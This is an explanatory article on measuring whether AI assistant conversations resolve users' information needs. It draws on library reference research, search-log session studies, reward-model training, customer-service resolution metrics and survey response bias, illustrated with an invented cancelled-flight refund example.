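# Measuring whether a conversation with an AI assistant resolved the user's information need

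## Information needs, conversations and per-turn ratings

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to look things up, fix problems and get work done, and one question often takes several messages to settle. However, developers mostly rate assistants one reply at a time. A person or another AI model reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Finding out whether the user got what they came for requires looking at the whole conversation, and sometimes at what happened afterwards.

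An information need is what a person has to find out or get done. It is resolved when the person has what they needed, according to a stated test. Both ideas are older than chat assistants. Librarians and designers of search systems had long known that a person's question is an unreliable guide to what they need.

### What people need and what they ask

In 1968 Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on long taped interviews with librarians in specialised libraries, many of whose clients were engineers and scientists. He described four levels that a question passes through before it reaches the librarian's desk:

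1. The visceral need is the actual need, before the person has put it into words. It may be only a vague dissatisfaction.
2. The conscious need is a description in the person's own head, still rambling and ambiguous.
3. The formalized need is a concrete statement of the question.
4. The compromised need is the question as the person finally puts it to the system, recast to fit what they expect the system to deliver.

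The librarian hears only the compromised version and has to infer the underlying need from it. One client in Taylor's interviews wanted an address from a directory, and the request grew into a search on molds. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed and turned out to need information on rat repellents. Most of the librarians thought that asking why the person wanted the information was critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain what it is for. Taylor also thought that an inquiry and its answer should not be treated as a single event, since the question changes as answers come in. He offered the four levels as convenient points on a continuum, and his interviews did not test them.

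Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, extended Taylor's idea and gave a reason for the gap. ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person recognises that what they know about a topic is somehow inadequate. They hypothesised that information needs arise from such anomalies and that the person usually cannot specify what would resolve them. Search systems of the time returned the text that most closely matched the request, which works if users can say exactly what they need and if a description of the need resembles the document that would meet it. Belkin and colleagues doubted both conditions. A document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from what the user does not know. In their design study, they judged that simple matching would suit only two of 35 people, though this was their own intuitive reading of a small sample.

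They also pointed out that people rarely want information for its own sake. They want it to deal with some problem, so the information is enough if it lets them deal with that problem.

Expressing an information need is easier with a chat assistant than with a 1982 search system, because users can write as much as they like and the assistant can ask questions back. Even so, users often don't express their needs fully. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), a classification of what people do with conversational AI, still lists resolving anomalous states of knowledge among the things people seek from it. More direct evidence comes from *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,058 people worked on tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models. As they worked, participants privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. A language model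 then scored how well the messages covered these notes, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). Messages averaged 3.22 for the user's reasons and only 2.00 for their reaction to the previous reply.

Three leading models of the time also tried to infer the notes from the conversation. Their guesses averaged 2.93 out of 5 for similarity to the real reasons and 2.54 for similarity to the real reactions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may explain some of this gap, because writing down one's thoughts can sharpen them. Still, the transcript alone clearly leaves out some of what the notes contain.

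Users often spread the details of a request over several messages. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, a study from the firm Aiso, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 670 conversations from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public research dataset, using simple word rules to detect nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a location or a correction. In 50% of the commercial conversations and 45% of the PRISM ones, at least one kind of detail appeared earlier but not in the user's last message. In 18% and 19% respectively, the last message introduced a kind of detail that had not come up before. The rules catch only explicit wording, so they probably miss many cases. A grader who sees only the last message and its reply would often be judging the reply against an incomplete request.

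### A cancelled flight

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and a conversation is a series of turns in one thread. Some papers count turns differently. Jin and colleagues appear to count each message as a turn, so their median conversation of eight turns would be about four turns here. A conversation also doesn't always correspond to a single need. In their data, 12.5% of user messages opened a completely new request partway through a conversation, and a person can also take an old problem to a new thread the next day.

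In an invented example, an airline cancels a traveller's flight, and the traveller asks an assistant how to get a refund. The assistant explains that airlines generally owe a refund to passengers who choose not to travel, and describes how to find the airline's refund form. The traveller then adds that they booked through an online agency. The second reply is sympathetic, lists the documents to collect and warns that refunds for agency bookings can take longer. The traveller asks for help wording the request, and the third reply is a polite, well-organised letter to the airline. The traveller writes "thanks" and leaves.

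All three replies are fluent, and raters would prefer each one to a typical alternative. But none of them mentioned that this claim has to go to the agency or that the agency accepts claims for only 30 days.

The 30-day limit is invented, but the agency's role has a real basis. A US rule in the eCFR, the online federal code, titled *Unfair and deceptive practices of ticket agents*, requires a ticket agent to promptly refund a cancelled flight when an eligible passenger asks, if the agent is the "merchant of record". The merchant of record is the business shown on the passenger's card statement as having taken the payment. The US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* advises people with agency tickets to contact the agency first, because the airline may have limited ability to help.

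Europe may soon set out a similar process. In October 2026 the European Parliament backed rules that would give the airline seven days to pass the money to the intermediary, and the intermediary another seven to pay the passenger, according to The Brussels Times' *Airlines face tougher refund rules as EU Parliament backs sweeping travel reforms* (2026). The measure still needed approval from the Council of the EU, the body of national ministers, as EconoTimes reported the next day in *EU Parliament Backs Standard Travel Claims and Flight Refund Deadlines* (2026).

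So the right advice depended on who took the payment, which the traveller had not mentioned and had no particular reason to. In Taylor's terms, the opening message was a compromised question. It asked for a procedure, when the traveller needed the money back. One of Taylor's librarians would probably have asked about the booking before recommending a form.

### How ratings of single replies train a reward model

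A per-turn preference rating is a judgement that one reply is good, or that it is better than another reply to the same message. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models with such judgements, describes the common ways to collect them. An app can show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply, or it can show two replies side by side and ask the rater to place their preference on a scale, for example from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce answers on such a scale to A or B before training.

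Raters are often paid workers who don't have the information need themselves. In a conversation of several turns, they normally compare replies only to the final message. When they compare replies at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the one they chose, so nobody finds out where the rejected reply would have led. Lambert also warns that the chosen reply need not be correct, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative and both can be wrong.

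People cannot rate every reply an assistant produces, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. A reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a reply. Training starts from an older statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which every item has a hidden positive strength. The chance that a rater prefers a to b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of the item's score r, this becomes:

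P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5.

Suppose a reward model scores two possible replies to the traveller's second message. Reply a, the sympathetic one with the list of documents, scores 2. Reply b, which curtly tells the traveller to check the airline's website, scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater would choose reply a about 73% of the time.

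The penalty in training, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose a and about 1.31 if the rater chose b. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons, which raises the scores of chosen replies relative to rejected ones. Developers then use the finished model to pick the best of several candidate replies, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the assistant learns to produce replies that score highly.

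The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A score of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning, and training does not set a score at which the user's need is met.

A standard reward model takes as input the prompt and one candidate reply, and in a chat the prompt can include all the earlier turns. When the model scores the second reply to the traveller, its input can therefore include the refund question and the remark about the agency, but not the third message, the "thanks" or anything the airline later wrote back. Human raters who judge that reply as soon as it is given also lack this later information.

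The ratings can still reflect a reply's consequences. A rater who knew how agency refunds work would presumably favour a reply that sent the traveller to the agency, and a reward model could learn from many such choices. But this happens only if one of the candidate replies contains that advice and the rater recognises its value without seeing what follows.

According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), the quality of a turn depends on both how helpful it is in the moment and how it shapes later turns. *CollabLLM* (2025) introduced a "multiturn-aware reward" to account for those later turns. It is calculated by simulating how the conversation might continue after a given reply and scoring the resulting conversations against the user's goal. This method still requires a way to score a whole conversation.

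### Evidence about the outcome

An outcome measure measures what a whole conversation achieved, such as whether the user completed the task or reported that the assistant solved the problem. The evidence can come from what the user says or does, what a judge concludes, or what turns out to be true. In the cancelled flight example, these sources lead to different conclusions.

The traveller said "thanks", and would quite possibly have answered yes to a survey asking whether the problem was solved. That is evidence of felt resolution, the user's belief that they have what they needed. The traveller had no reason to doubt this at the time. Users can also keep quiet about a bad reply. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the private notes, but 450 in the messages from the same conversations.

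The traveller left after three turns without repeating the question. A log of the conversation would look much the same whether they had got what they needed or politely given up.

A human or language-model judge could read the transcript and label the conversation a success or a failure. A judge familiar with agency bookings might notice that the letter is addressed to the airline, while another might see three helpful replies and a thank-you. Neither can tell from the transcript who took the payment.

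The outcome of the refund claim is better evidence of whether the conversation resolved the traveller's need than anything in the transcript, but it comes late, and the assistant's developer will probably never hear about it. For example, the airline might answer after five weeks that the traveller must claim through the agency, whose 30-day limit has passed.

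## Deciding what counts as resolved

Whether the traveller's conversation about the cancelled flight counts as a success depends on what a team chooses to count, what it accepts as evidence of success, and how long it waits for that evidence. The team should make these choices before it collects data, because afterwards it can easily favour the rules that produce a better number, even without meaning to.

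### Conversations, sessions and tasks

Conversations are the easiest unit to count because the chat software already separates them. But a conversation doesn't always correspond to a single need, since people change the subject partway through or return to an old problem in a new conversation.

Search researchers faced a harder version of this problem because a search log is a stream of separate queries with no threads. They usually grouped a user's queries into sessions with a time-out, ending a session once the user had been inactive for a fixed period, conventionally 30 minutes. If someone searches at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:50, the first two queries form one session and the third starts another. The rule uses only timestamps and ignores what the queries are about. It therefore puts flight refunds and a pasta recipe in the same session if someone looks up both within five minutes, and it splits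 research on refunds into two sessions if the person takes a long lunch partway through.

Jones and Klinkner (2008), in *Beyond The Session Timeout*, pointed out that people issue several search queries to accomplish a task, whether small or large, and proposed grouping queries by task rather than by session timeout. *Segmentation of Search Topics in Query Logs* (Klinkner, 2011), a patent application, distinguishes a goal, which is a specific task, from a mission, which is an extended one. For example, getting a refund might be a goal within the mission of rescuing a holiday. The system compares pairs of queries to determine whether they share a goal or a mission, and marks a boundary where the user switched.

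Time-outs can combine several tasks into one session or split one need across several, and later papers describe both problems. *Extracting Hierarchies of Search Tasks & Subtasks via a Bayesian Nonparametric Approach* (2017) cites research in which over half of search sessions contained more than two tasks. *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For* (2022) gives an example log in which one need spans four sessions.

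Grouping queries by task introduces its own errors. *Automatic Taxonomy Extraction from Query Logs with no Additional Sources of Information* (2015) uses a method by Gayo-Avello that decides whether two queries belong together by combining how close they are in time with how similar their wording is. The method can count similar queries as one need even when they are half an hour or more apart, but it also does so for completely different queries sent at the same moment. It scored highest of the methods Gayo-Avello compared, with 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false links. It would probably do worse on chats, where a user can turn to something new within seconds.

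*Extracting Hierarchies of Search Tasks & Subtasks* notes that links between queries can also form long chains, which put several different tasks in one group. A query about a flight refund might be linked to one about a hotel refund, then to one about hotels in Lisbon, then to one about restaurants in Lisbon. Each link looks reasonable, but the refund claim and the restaurant search are separate tasks.

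*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests from AI agents, used both meaning and time to group queries into sessions. Agents can send queries quickly and in parallel, so time gaps alone would not separate their tasks. The researchers added each query to the active session it best continued, if it continued one well enough, and ended a session after ten minutes without a query. Only 0.92% of the query pairs that the study's model classified as continuous were more than ten minutes apart, so the cutoff separated few related queries. The same cutoff would not work for people, who may have to wait days for an airline to reply before they ask their next question.

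In a chat log, the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose the traveller asks about the flight refund and a hotel booking in the same thread, and only the refund advice works. The next day the traveller opens a new thread about the hotel, and this time the advice works.

| Unit | Number of units | Resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, where success means meeting every need in it | 2 | 1 (50%) |
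| Need within a conversation | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| Need across conversations | 2 | 2 (100%) |

All three figures are correct. Counting conversations takes little work and may be good enough for comparing two versions of an assistant on similar traffic. Counting needs within a conversation shows that the failure was in the first hotel advice. Counting needs across conversations comes closest to what the traveller cares about, but it doesn't show the lost day. It also requires linking threads from the same person, which fails if they switch accounts or assistants. For most purposes, it seems best to count needs within each conversation and record separately whether the same need came up again later.

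### Felt and actual resolution

The next choice is what makes a need resolved. Felt resolution depends on what the user believes, while actual resolution depends on a stated test, and either can occur without the other:

| | The user has what they needed | The user lacks what they needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user believes the problem is solved | The assistant sends the traveller to the agency, which pays. The traveller considers the matter closed. | The traveller leaves happily with a well-written letter to the wrong company. |
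| The user believes the problem is not solved | The traveller files the right claim, sees no confirmation and assumes that it failed. The money arrives ten days later. | The assistant recommends the same airline form three times, and the traveller gives up. |

A survey at the end of the conversation can separate the two rows, subject to the usual biases of user reports, but not the columns. The most harmful case may well be when the user wrongly believes the problem is solved, because they then stop looking for help. If the assistant had plainly failed, the traveller would probably have kept searching and might have found the agency's form within the 30 days.

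Belief also changes over time. The traveller would report success on the first day and failure in the sixth week, so a figure for felt resolution needs a date.

Measuring actual resolution requires a test that someone can apply. For the refund, the test might be whether the advice was correct, whether the traveller filed the right claim, or whether the money arrived. These tests can give different results, for example if the agency goes bankrupt after receiving a correct claim. A developer judging the assistant has good reason to test the advice, since the assistant has no influence over the agency's finances. The traveller cares about the money, and Belkin and colleagues would presumably have chosen the traveller's test.

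Disappointing but accurate answers are hard to classify. Suppose a user asks about a refund for a non-refundable ticket on a flight that ran as planned. If the assistant explains that the airline owes nothing, it has met a need to find out whether a refund is due, but not a need to get the money back. People labelling such conversations will disagree unless their instructions specify which need counts.

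Measuring resolution requires more labels than "resolved" and "unresolved". A conversation is partly resolved if the user got some of what they needed, such as help with a refund but not with a hotel. Labeling each need separately removes many of these cases, though a single need can also have several parts.

Another label is for conversations with no information need, such as a user typing "hello" and leaving, a test message, or spam. These should not count toward the total, because there was nothing to resolve.

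The "unknown" label is for conversations where the evidence doesn't show whether the user's need was resolved, and these should stay in the total. Without this label, annotators have to guess, and readers of the final count can't tell the guesses from the well-supported labels.

### Silent departures and the follow-up window

Many unknown cases come from users who leave without saying whether they got what they needed. They may have found what they wanted or lost patience, so search researchers distinguish good abandonment from bad. The measure's designer has to decide whether to count these cases as successes, failures or unknowns. If most users leave silently, this decision can affect the result more than the assistant's quality does.

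Waiting to see whether the user comes back helps in judging whether a conversation resolved their need. The follow-up window is the period in which a return counts as a sign that the first conversation failed. Suppose 700 people finish with a support bot without asking for a member of staff, and 90 of them return within 24 hours, 150 within 72 hours and 190 within a week. The number of apparent successes is then 610, 550 or 510, depending only on the window.

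A longer window catches more failures, but it also catches more people who come back with an unrelated question. Someone has to check whether the second conversation concerns the same need, which raises the same difficulties as grouping queries by task.

The right waiting period depends on how soon a user would notice a failure. If a password reset fails, the user knows within a minute. Refunds take longer, up to 14 days for an agency booking even under the proposed European rules, so a traveller claiming one would often not know after 72 hours whether the claim had succeeded.

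Reporting dates can also distort the count. If a company closes its monthly figures on the evening of the 31st, customers who wrote on the 30th have had only about a day to return. Their conversations will look more successful than those from the 10th. The company can fix this by waiting three more days or by leaving out the most recent conversations.

Even a well-chosen window covers only the channels the company can see. A customer who phones instead, asks a friend or moves to a competitor looks the same in the chat log as a satisfied one.

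### One customer-service log, three resolution rates

Customer service offers a clear case of how far these definitions can pull apart. Three measures are easy to confuse:

- Containment is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff.
- Assumed resolution also requires that the customer leaves without asking for more help, and in stricter versions that they stay away for a set period.
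- Confirmed resolution requires the customer to state that the answer solved the problem, for example by pressing "yes" when the bot asks.

A hypothetical log contains 1,000 conversations, each from a different customer. The bot transfers 300 of them to staff and handles the other 700 alone. Of those 700 customers, 150 return within 72 hours. Of the remaining 550, 90 confirm that the bot solved their problem and 460 say nothing.

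| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Assumed resolution, 72-hour window | (700 − 150) / 1,000 | 55% |
| Confirmed resolution | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |

The 70% measures workload. It can support claims about how many conversations staff did not have to take on, and so about short-term savings, but not about how customers fared. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on support bots, observes that a customer whose problem was solved and one who gave up after the third irrelevant answer both close the chat without reaching an employee. A dashboard that tracks containment counts both as successes.

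The 55% figure shows only that 550 customers neither reached staff nor came back within three days. It can overestimate or underestimate how many had their problem resolved. Some of the 550 gave up, phoned instead or left with wrong information. Some of the 150 who returned may have come back with a new problem after the first was solved.

The 9% means that at least 90 customers felt the bot had helped, if they meant what they pressed. Fewer than 90 may have had their need resolved, since the traveller with the misaddressed letter might also have pressed "yes". The 9% is also a poor estimate of how many customers were satisfied, because it counts all 460 silent customers as failures.

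If the company counts every return as a failure, felt resolution by the bot alone lies somewhere between 9% and 55%. The log can't narrow that range, because the whole gap consists of customers who said nothing, but the company could contact a random sample of them. Suppose it contacts 100, and 40 say their problem was solved. That suggests about 184 of the 460 would say the same. Adding the 90 confirmed cases makes 274, or roughly 27% of all conversations. Sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 23% and 32%. This assumes all 100 people answer, but customers who ignored the bot's question may well ignore the company's too.

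Including conversations in which the user had no information need also changes the results. If 100 of the 460 silent conversations were spam or test messages, excluding them would reduce the total to 900. Containment would fall to 67% and assumed resolution to 50%, while confirmed resolution would rise to 10%.

Some people in the industry now argue that containment is the wrong target. In September 2026 the analyst Zeus Kerravala said that companies should judge these systems on whether they completed the customer's needs "across the full journey" (Knight, 2026, *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution*). That would mean counting needs across conversations, including any that staff finish. Kerravala was speaking at an event that drew on vendors such as Zoom and Talkdesk, so his remark is better evidence of how the industry talks about its products than of what companies measure.

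### New York City's proposed counts

New York City may soon require businesses to keep such figures. On October 20, 2026, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against customer-service "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps giving people menus or answers that don't address their problem.

Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, and to any service in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one.

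Accounts of the proposal differ on how firmly it would guarantee access to a human. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people to an agent quickly if the chatbot can't fulfil their request. Brinsa describes a looser rule, under which the city would presume that a business with no route to a person was in violation, but the business could try to rebut this. If no staff were available or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a callback with a stated timeframe.

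The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. The city had scheduled a hearing for November 19, and the public can comment until December 18, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). Sundaram reported that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would then get a transition period.

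Brinsa lists figures that businesses would have to compile at least once a year, and two of them bear on resolution: the number of automated interactions resolved without a transfer to a person, and the number involving a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours.

The first figure improves on containment only if "resolved" requires more than the absence of a transfer. A business that counted every conversation without a transfer as resolved would report 700 for the invented log. The second figure helps check this, because customers tend to come back when a bot rarely solves their problems. Brinsa notes that the second figure would still miss customers who gave up for good.

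To calculate the 55%, the business has to link each return to the conversation before it, because subtracting one total from the other can give the wrong figure. If 60 of the 300 customers who reached staff also came back within 72 hours, the repeat count would be 210, and subtracting it from 700 would give 490 instead of 550. A customer who came back four times would also add four to the repeat count.

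It would also remain unclear whether the 300 transferred conversations were resolved. According to a summary on Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the required logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative. They would not show whether anyone then corrected the charge or made the promised call.

Annual totals also mix easy problems with hard ones. Brinsa reports that the city's justification for the rule cites a 2023 Gartner survey of customers who had used a chatbot. They got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17% of the time. Both figures have probably changed since then, but the gap still matters for comparisons. At those rates, a shop whose customers brought 80 returns and 20 billing disputes would resolve about 50% of them, while a shop with 20 returns and 80 disputes would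 resolve about 25% with the same bot. To compare the two shops fairly, the city would need separate counts for each type of problem.

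## Asking users whether their problem was solved

The simplest way to find out whether a conversation met a user's need is to ask the user, who knows what they wanted better than anyone reading the log. But the result depends on when the developer asks, how the question is worded and which users reply.

### When to ask

Users can rate a reply with one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The rating shows whether they liked that reply but gives little information about the rest of the conversation. Some such reactions are also rare, such as "Love" reactions to replies from Meta's assistant.

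A question at the end covers the whole conversation, but users may give too much weight to the last reply. The developer also has to guess when the conversation is over, since many people just stop typing. A question sent days later reaches users after they have acted on the advice, but the developer needs a way to contact them, and they may have forgotten the details.

The traveller with the cancelled flight might respond like this:

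| Question | Likely answer |
| --- | --- |
| Thumb under the third reply | Up, because the letter reads well |
| "Is your problem solved?" at the end of the conversation | "Yes" |
| The same question a week later | "Too early to tell", because the airline has not replied |
| The same question six weeks later | "No" |

Only the last answer reveals the failure. As with the follow-up window, the right delay before asking depends on how soon the user would notice a failure. Asking everyone twice would annoy users, so a reasonable compromise is to ask everyone one short question at the end of the conversation and ask a random sample again later.

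### The 55 percent rule

Reference librarians, who answer the public's questions at a library desk, were the first to test user reports at length. Early surveys of library users were very positive. *Development and Testing of a Reference Transaction Assessment Instrument* (Murfin and Gugelchuk, 1987) cites a reviewer who remarked in 1964 that paying for testimonials could hardly have produced better results. Around 1970, researchers began sending people to reference desks with questions whose answers the researchers already knew. These tests, called unobtrusive because the librarians did not know who was testing them, suggested that librarians answered only about half of factual questions correctly.

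The best-known of these studies is by Hernon and McClure (1986), which Tewell (2010) reviews in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*. Graduate students posed as patrons at 26 public and academic libraries that held US government publications. They asked 390 questions, and the librarians answered 241 (62%) correctly. Hernon and McClure combined this result with those of earlier unobtrusive studies to derive the "55 percent rule", which states that librarians correctly answer about 55% of questions about facts and publications. Tewell summarises this research as putting accuracy between 50% and 62%.

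*Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (Whitlatch, 1989) breaks down the 149 failures. The librarian supplied wrong information in 96 cases, said "don't know" without referring the student elsewhere in 30, and wrongly claimed that the library had no suitable source in 23. A real patron would have recognised a "don't know" as a failure, but one who received wrong information, as happened in about a quarter of all 390 cases, might well have left satisfied.

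The rule covers only part of what librarians do. Whitlatch classified 256 real questions from five academic libraries in California. Only 11% asked for a specific fact, 18% concerned a particular publication, and 71% asked for material on a subject or for help using the library's sources. The students in unobtrusive tests also had no real purpose to explain, so librarians missed clues that an ordinary patron might give. Tewell cites a critic who thought the method better suited to ranking libraries than to judging the quality of their service.

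### Polite answers

Some librarians objected that accuracy was too narrow a measure. In 1989 Joan Durrance proposed asking patrons whether they would go back to the same librarian. Library students again posed as patrons, and 60% to 64% of them said they would probably return (Jardine, 1995, *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*).

Jardine put the same question to real patrons at the University at Albany, and 99 out of 100 said yes. The librarians might have been better, but the circumstances also encouraged patrons to answer kindly. The librarians knew about the survey, and the student who gave out the forms worked from behind their desk. Durrance's observers probably felt less grateful, because they had no problem of their own for the librarian to solve.

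Six of Jardine's 100 patrons did not report a satisfactory answer, yet five of those six were "very satisfied" with the librarian. Some explained that the information was unavailable and that the librarian was not at fault, so the two responses may be consistent. But this makes willingness to return a poor measure of resolution.

*Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library* (Elzy, Nourie and colleagues, 1991) measured courtesy and accuracy in the same exchanges. Students asked 19 librarians at Illinois State University a total of 190 test questions and rated how helpful and approachable each librarian was. The researchers separately scored the answers. In 36 cases (19%), the student received a wrong answer, an unsuitable source or an unsuitable referral.

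The correlation between the librarians' accuracy and the students' ratings was only 0.25, so accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. One librarian had the third-highest rating for attitude but below-average accuracy. The students seem to have rewarded visible effort. Librarians who spent at least four minutes with a student tended to get better ratings, although time spent had no clear relationship with accuracy.

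People may feel less obliged to be polite to software, but they don't always tell it when they are unhappy. In *ThoughtTrace*, participants' messages expressed less than half of the dissatisfaction they noted privately. Users could also give a long, friendly reply credit for effort, as they might a patient librarian.

### Better questions

Murfin and Gugelchuk blamed vague questions for much of the inflation in patron survey ratings. If a library asks only "How satisfied were you?", patrons can combine their opinions of the answer, the librarian's manner and the whole visit into one rating. Vagueness may also push ratings up. In an experiment they cite, 24 people judged whether articles were relevant to a stated requirement. When the requirement was general, the participants were less certain and gave higher ratings.

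Their form therefore asked about the information and the service separately. Patrons chose among six descriptions of what they had found, from "just what was wanted" to nothing. One option, that the information matched the request but was "not really what I wanted", reflected the gap Taylor had described between a question and the need behind it. An exchange counted as a success only if the patron found just what they wanted, was satisfied with it and ticked none of nine reasons for dissatisfaction.

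In a trial covering 531 exchanges at 15 academic libraries, 79% of patrons were completely satisfied with the service, but on questions about facts and statistics, 46% had found just what they wanted. Two unobtrusive studies had measured accuracy at 49% and 57%, and the three figures did not differ significantly. Murfin and Gugelchuk took this as support for the form's validity.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The 46% comes from 95 questions, and nobody checked whether those patrons had received correct answers. Some may have accepted wrong answers and others rejected correct ones without changing the average. By contrast, when Whitlatch's patrons were asked whether they could locate the materials they needed, 79% of those with factual questions said yes. That was only 28 people at other libraries, but the question's looser wording probably contributed to the higher figure.

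Whitlatch's survey also shows how much the results depend on what patrons are asked. Across all types of reference question, 66% of patrons found what they needed, 75% were very highly satisfied, and 57% were both. So roughly a quarter of the very satisfied patrons had not found everything they needed.

"Was this helpful?" has the same weakness as a general satisfaction question. The traveller could truthfully answer yes even after learning that the letter had gone to the wrong company, because the draft was still useful. "Is your problem solved?" is about the result, but it is hard to answer for someone who has just learned that no refund is due. "Did you get what you came for?" covers more cases, but the user has to decide what they came for.

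Bunge, in *Gathering and Using Patron and Librarian Perceptions of Question-Answering Success*, advises against making people choose between only "answered" and "not answered", because they report incomplete success more readily when they can choose "partially". A third of Whitlatch's patrons with subject questions had found some but not all of what they needed, and a yes-or-no question would have hidden this. A chat survey could offer "yes", "partly", "no" and "too early to tell", which still takes only one click.

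### Two accounts of the same exchange

Bunge and Murfin used this form in the Wisconsin-Ohio Reference Evaluation Program, which collected reports from both the patron and the librarian. The two reports were on a single sheet, marked with matching codes. At the end of the exchange, the librarian tore the sheet in two, gave one part to the patron and filled in the other. By September 1990, the program had collected about 6,000 questions from 42 public libraries and more than 5,000 from 48 academic libraries.

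| | Public libraries | Academic libraries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patron found just what they wanted and was completely satisfied | 60% | 56% |
| The same, plus patrons who found approximately what they wanted | 71% | 68% |
| Librarian reported finding the answer | 72% | 68% |
| Patron and librarian agreed on "found", "partly found" or "not found" | 68% | 65% |

Librarians look about 12 points too optimistic by the strict measure, but the gap almost disappears under the looser one. Even so, patron and librarian disagreed about roughly a third of individual exchanges, so similar totals can hide many disagreements. Likewise, if an assistant's estimate of its own success rate matched the users' reports, that would not show that it could identify its failures.

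Patrons' reports did vary with the service they received. In academic libraries, reported success was 18 points lower when librarians only pointed to a source than when they joined the search. Joining the search may have produced better answers. But given what Elzy and colleagues found about time and ratings, patrons' appreciation of the effort may explain some of the difference.

### What users cannot judge

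Neither the patron nor the librarian in the Wisconsin-Ohio exchanges had to check the answer against the facts. Bunge warns that patrons often don't know what information the library could have provided, and so report satisfaction with answers that are wrong, incomplete or out of date. Murfin and Gugelchuk accept that experts should judge quality against an outside standard. But they argue that only patrons know their own purposes and constraints, so an expert who disagrees with a patron may have misunderstood what the patron needed.

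Users seem to be good judges of whether an answer fits their situation as they understand it, but unreliable judges of whether it is true. They can even approve of replies that harm them. Asking them later helps when later events show whether the answer was right, as when a refund never arrives. It helps much less when someone wanted a historical date and never has reason to look it up again.

More recent work on AI systems also separates success from feeling. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, studied systems that help people with tasks such as finding and booking a restaurant. Paid participants received a goal and tried to complete it with each of three systems. They then said whether the system had provided all the information and how they felt. The researchers also tested the systems with a simulated user and a program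 that checked each conversation against the goal:

| System | Success reported by people | Success in simulation | Feeling reported by people (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EmoLoop, an earlier system | 83% | 37% | 3.86 |
| LUSTER-base, the new system without emotion training | 88% | 54% | 4.05 |
| LUSTER, the full new system | 91% | 58% | 4.22 |

All three measures rank the systems in the same order, but the two success rates are far apart. This gap doesn't prove that people overestimated success, because the simulated user wrote differently, the checking program could misread replies, and a simulated success also required any necessary booking. Participants could check the result against a written goal, which people with their own problems usually lack, but they had little way to check whether the information was true.

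Feng and colleagues also trained versions of the system solely to improve the simulated user's mood. With one language model, the mood score rose from 0.34 to 0.40, on a scale from -1 to 1, while task success fell from 55% to 49%. With another model, both mood and task success rose. Since users' mood can improve whether results get better or worse, there is good reason to ask about mood and results separately.

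### Who answers

In the library surveys, someone handed over the form in person. The Wisconsin-Ohio programme obtained both forms for 93% of sampled questions in public libraries and 85% in academic ones, and Whitlatch obtained matching forms for 257 of 397 exchanges (65%). A pop-up question in a chat window is much easier to ignore, so assistants probably get far fewer answers. The participants in the study by Feng and colleagues were paid, so their ratings don't show who would respond in ordinary use.

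A low response rate biases the result only if users whose needs were met respond at a different rate from the others. Suppose an assistant meets the user's need in 600 of 1,000 conversations. If 10% of those users and 20% of the rest answer the survey, the developer receives 60 "yes" answers and 80 "no" answers. The reported resolution rate is then 60 out of 140, or 43%, while the true rate is 60%.

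In general, if R is the true resolution rate, a is the response rate among users with resolved needs and b is the response rate among the others:

reported rate = aR / (aR + b(1 − R))

Doubling both response rates, to 20% and 40%, would give the developer twice as many answers but the same error. The result would still be 43%, because it depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

Weighting can repair this if the log shows what drives the difference. Suppose half of the conversations concern returns and half concern billing disputes, and people with disputes are keener to answer:

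| | Returns | Billing disputes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Actually resolved | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Response rate | 6% | 22% | 14% |
| Survey answers | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| "Yes" answers | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Weight of each answer | 16.7 | 4.5 | |
| Weighted "yes" answers | 450 | 150 | 600 |

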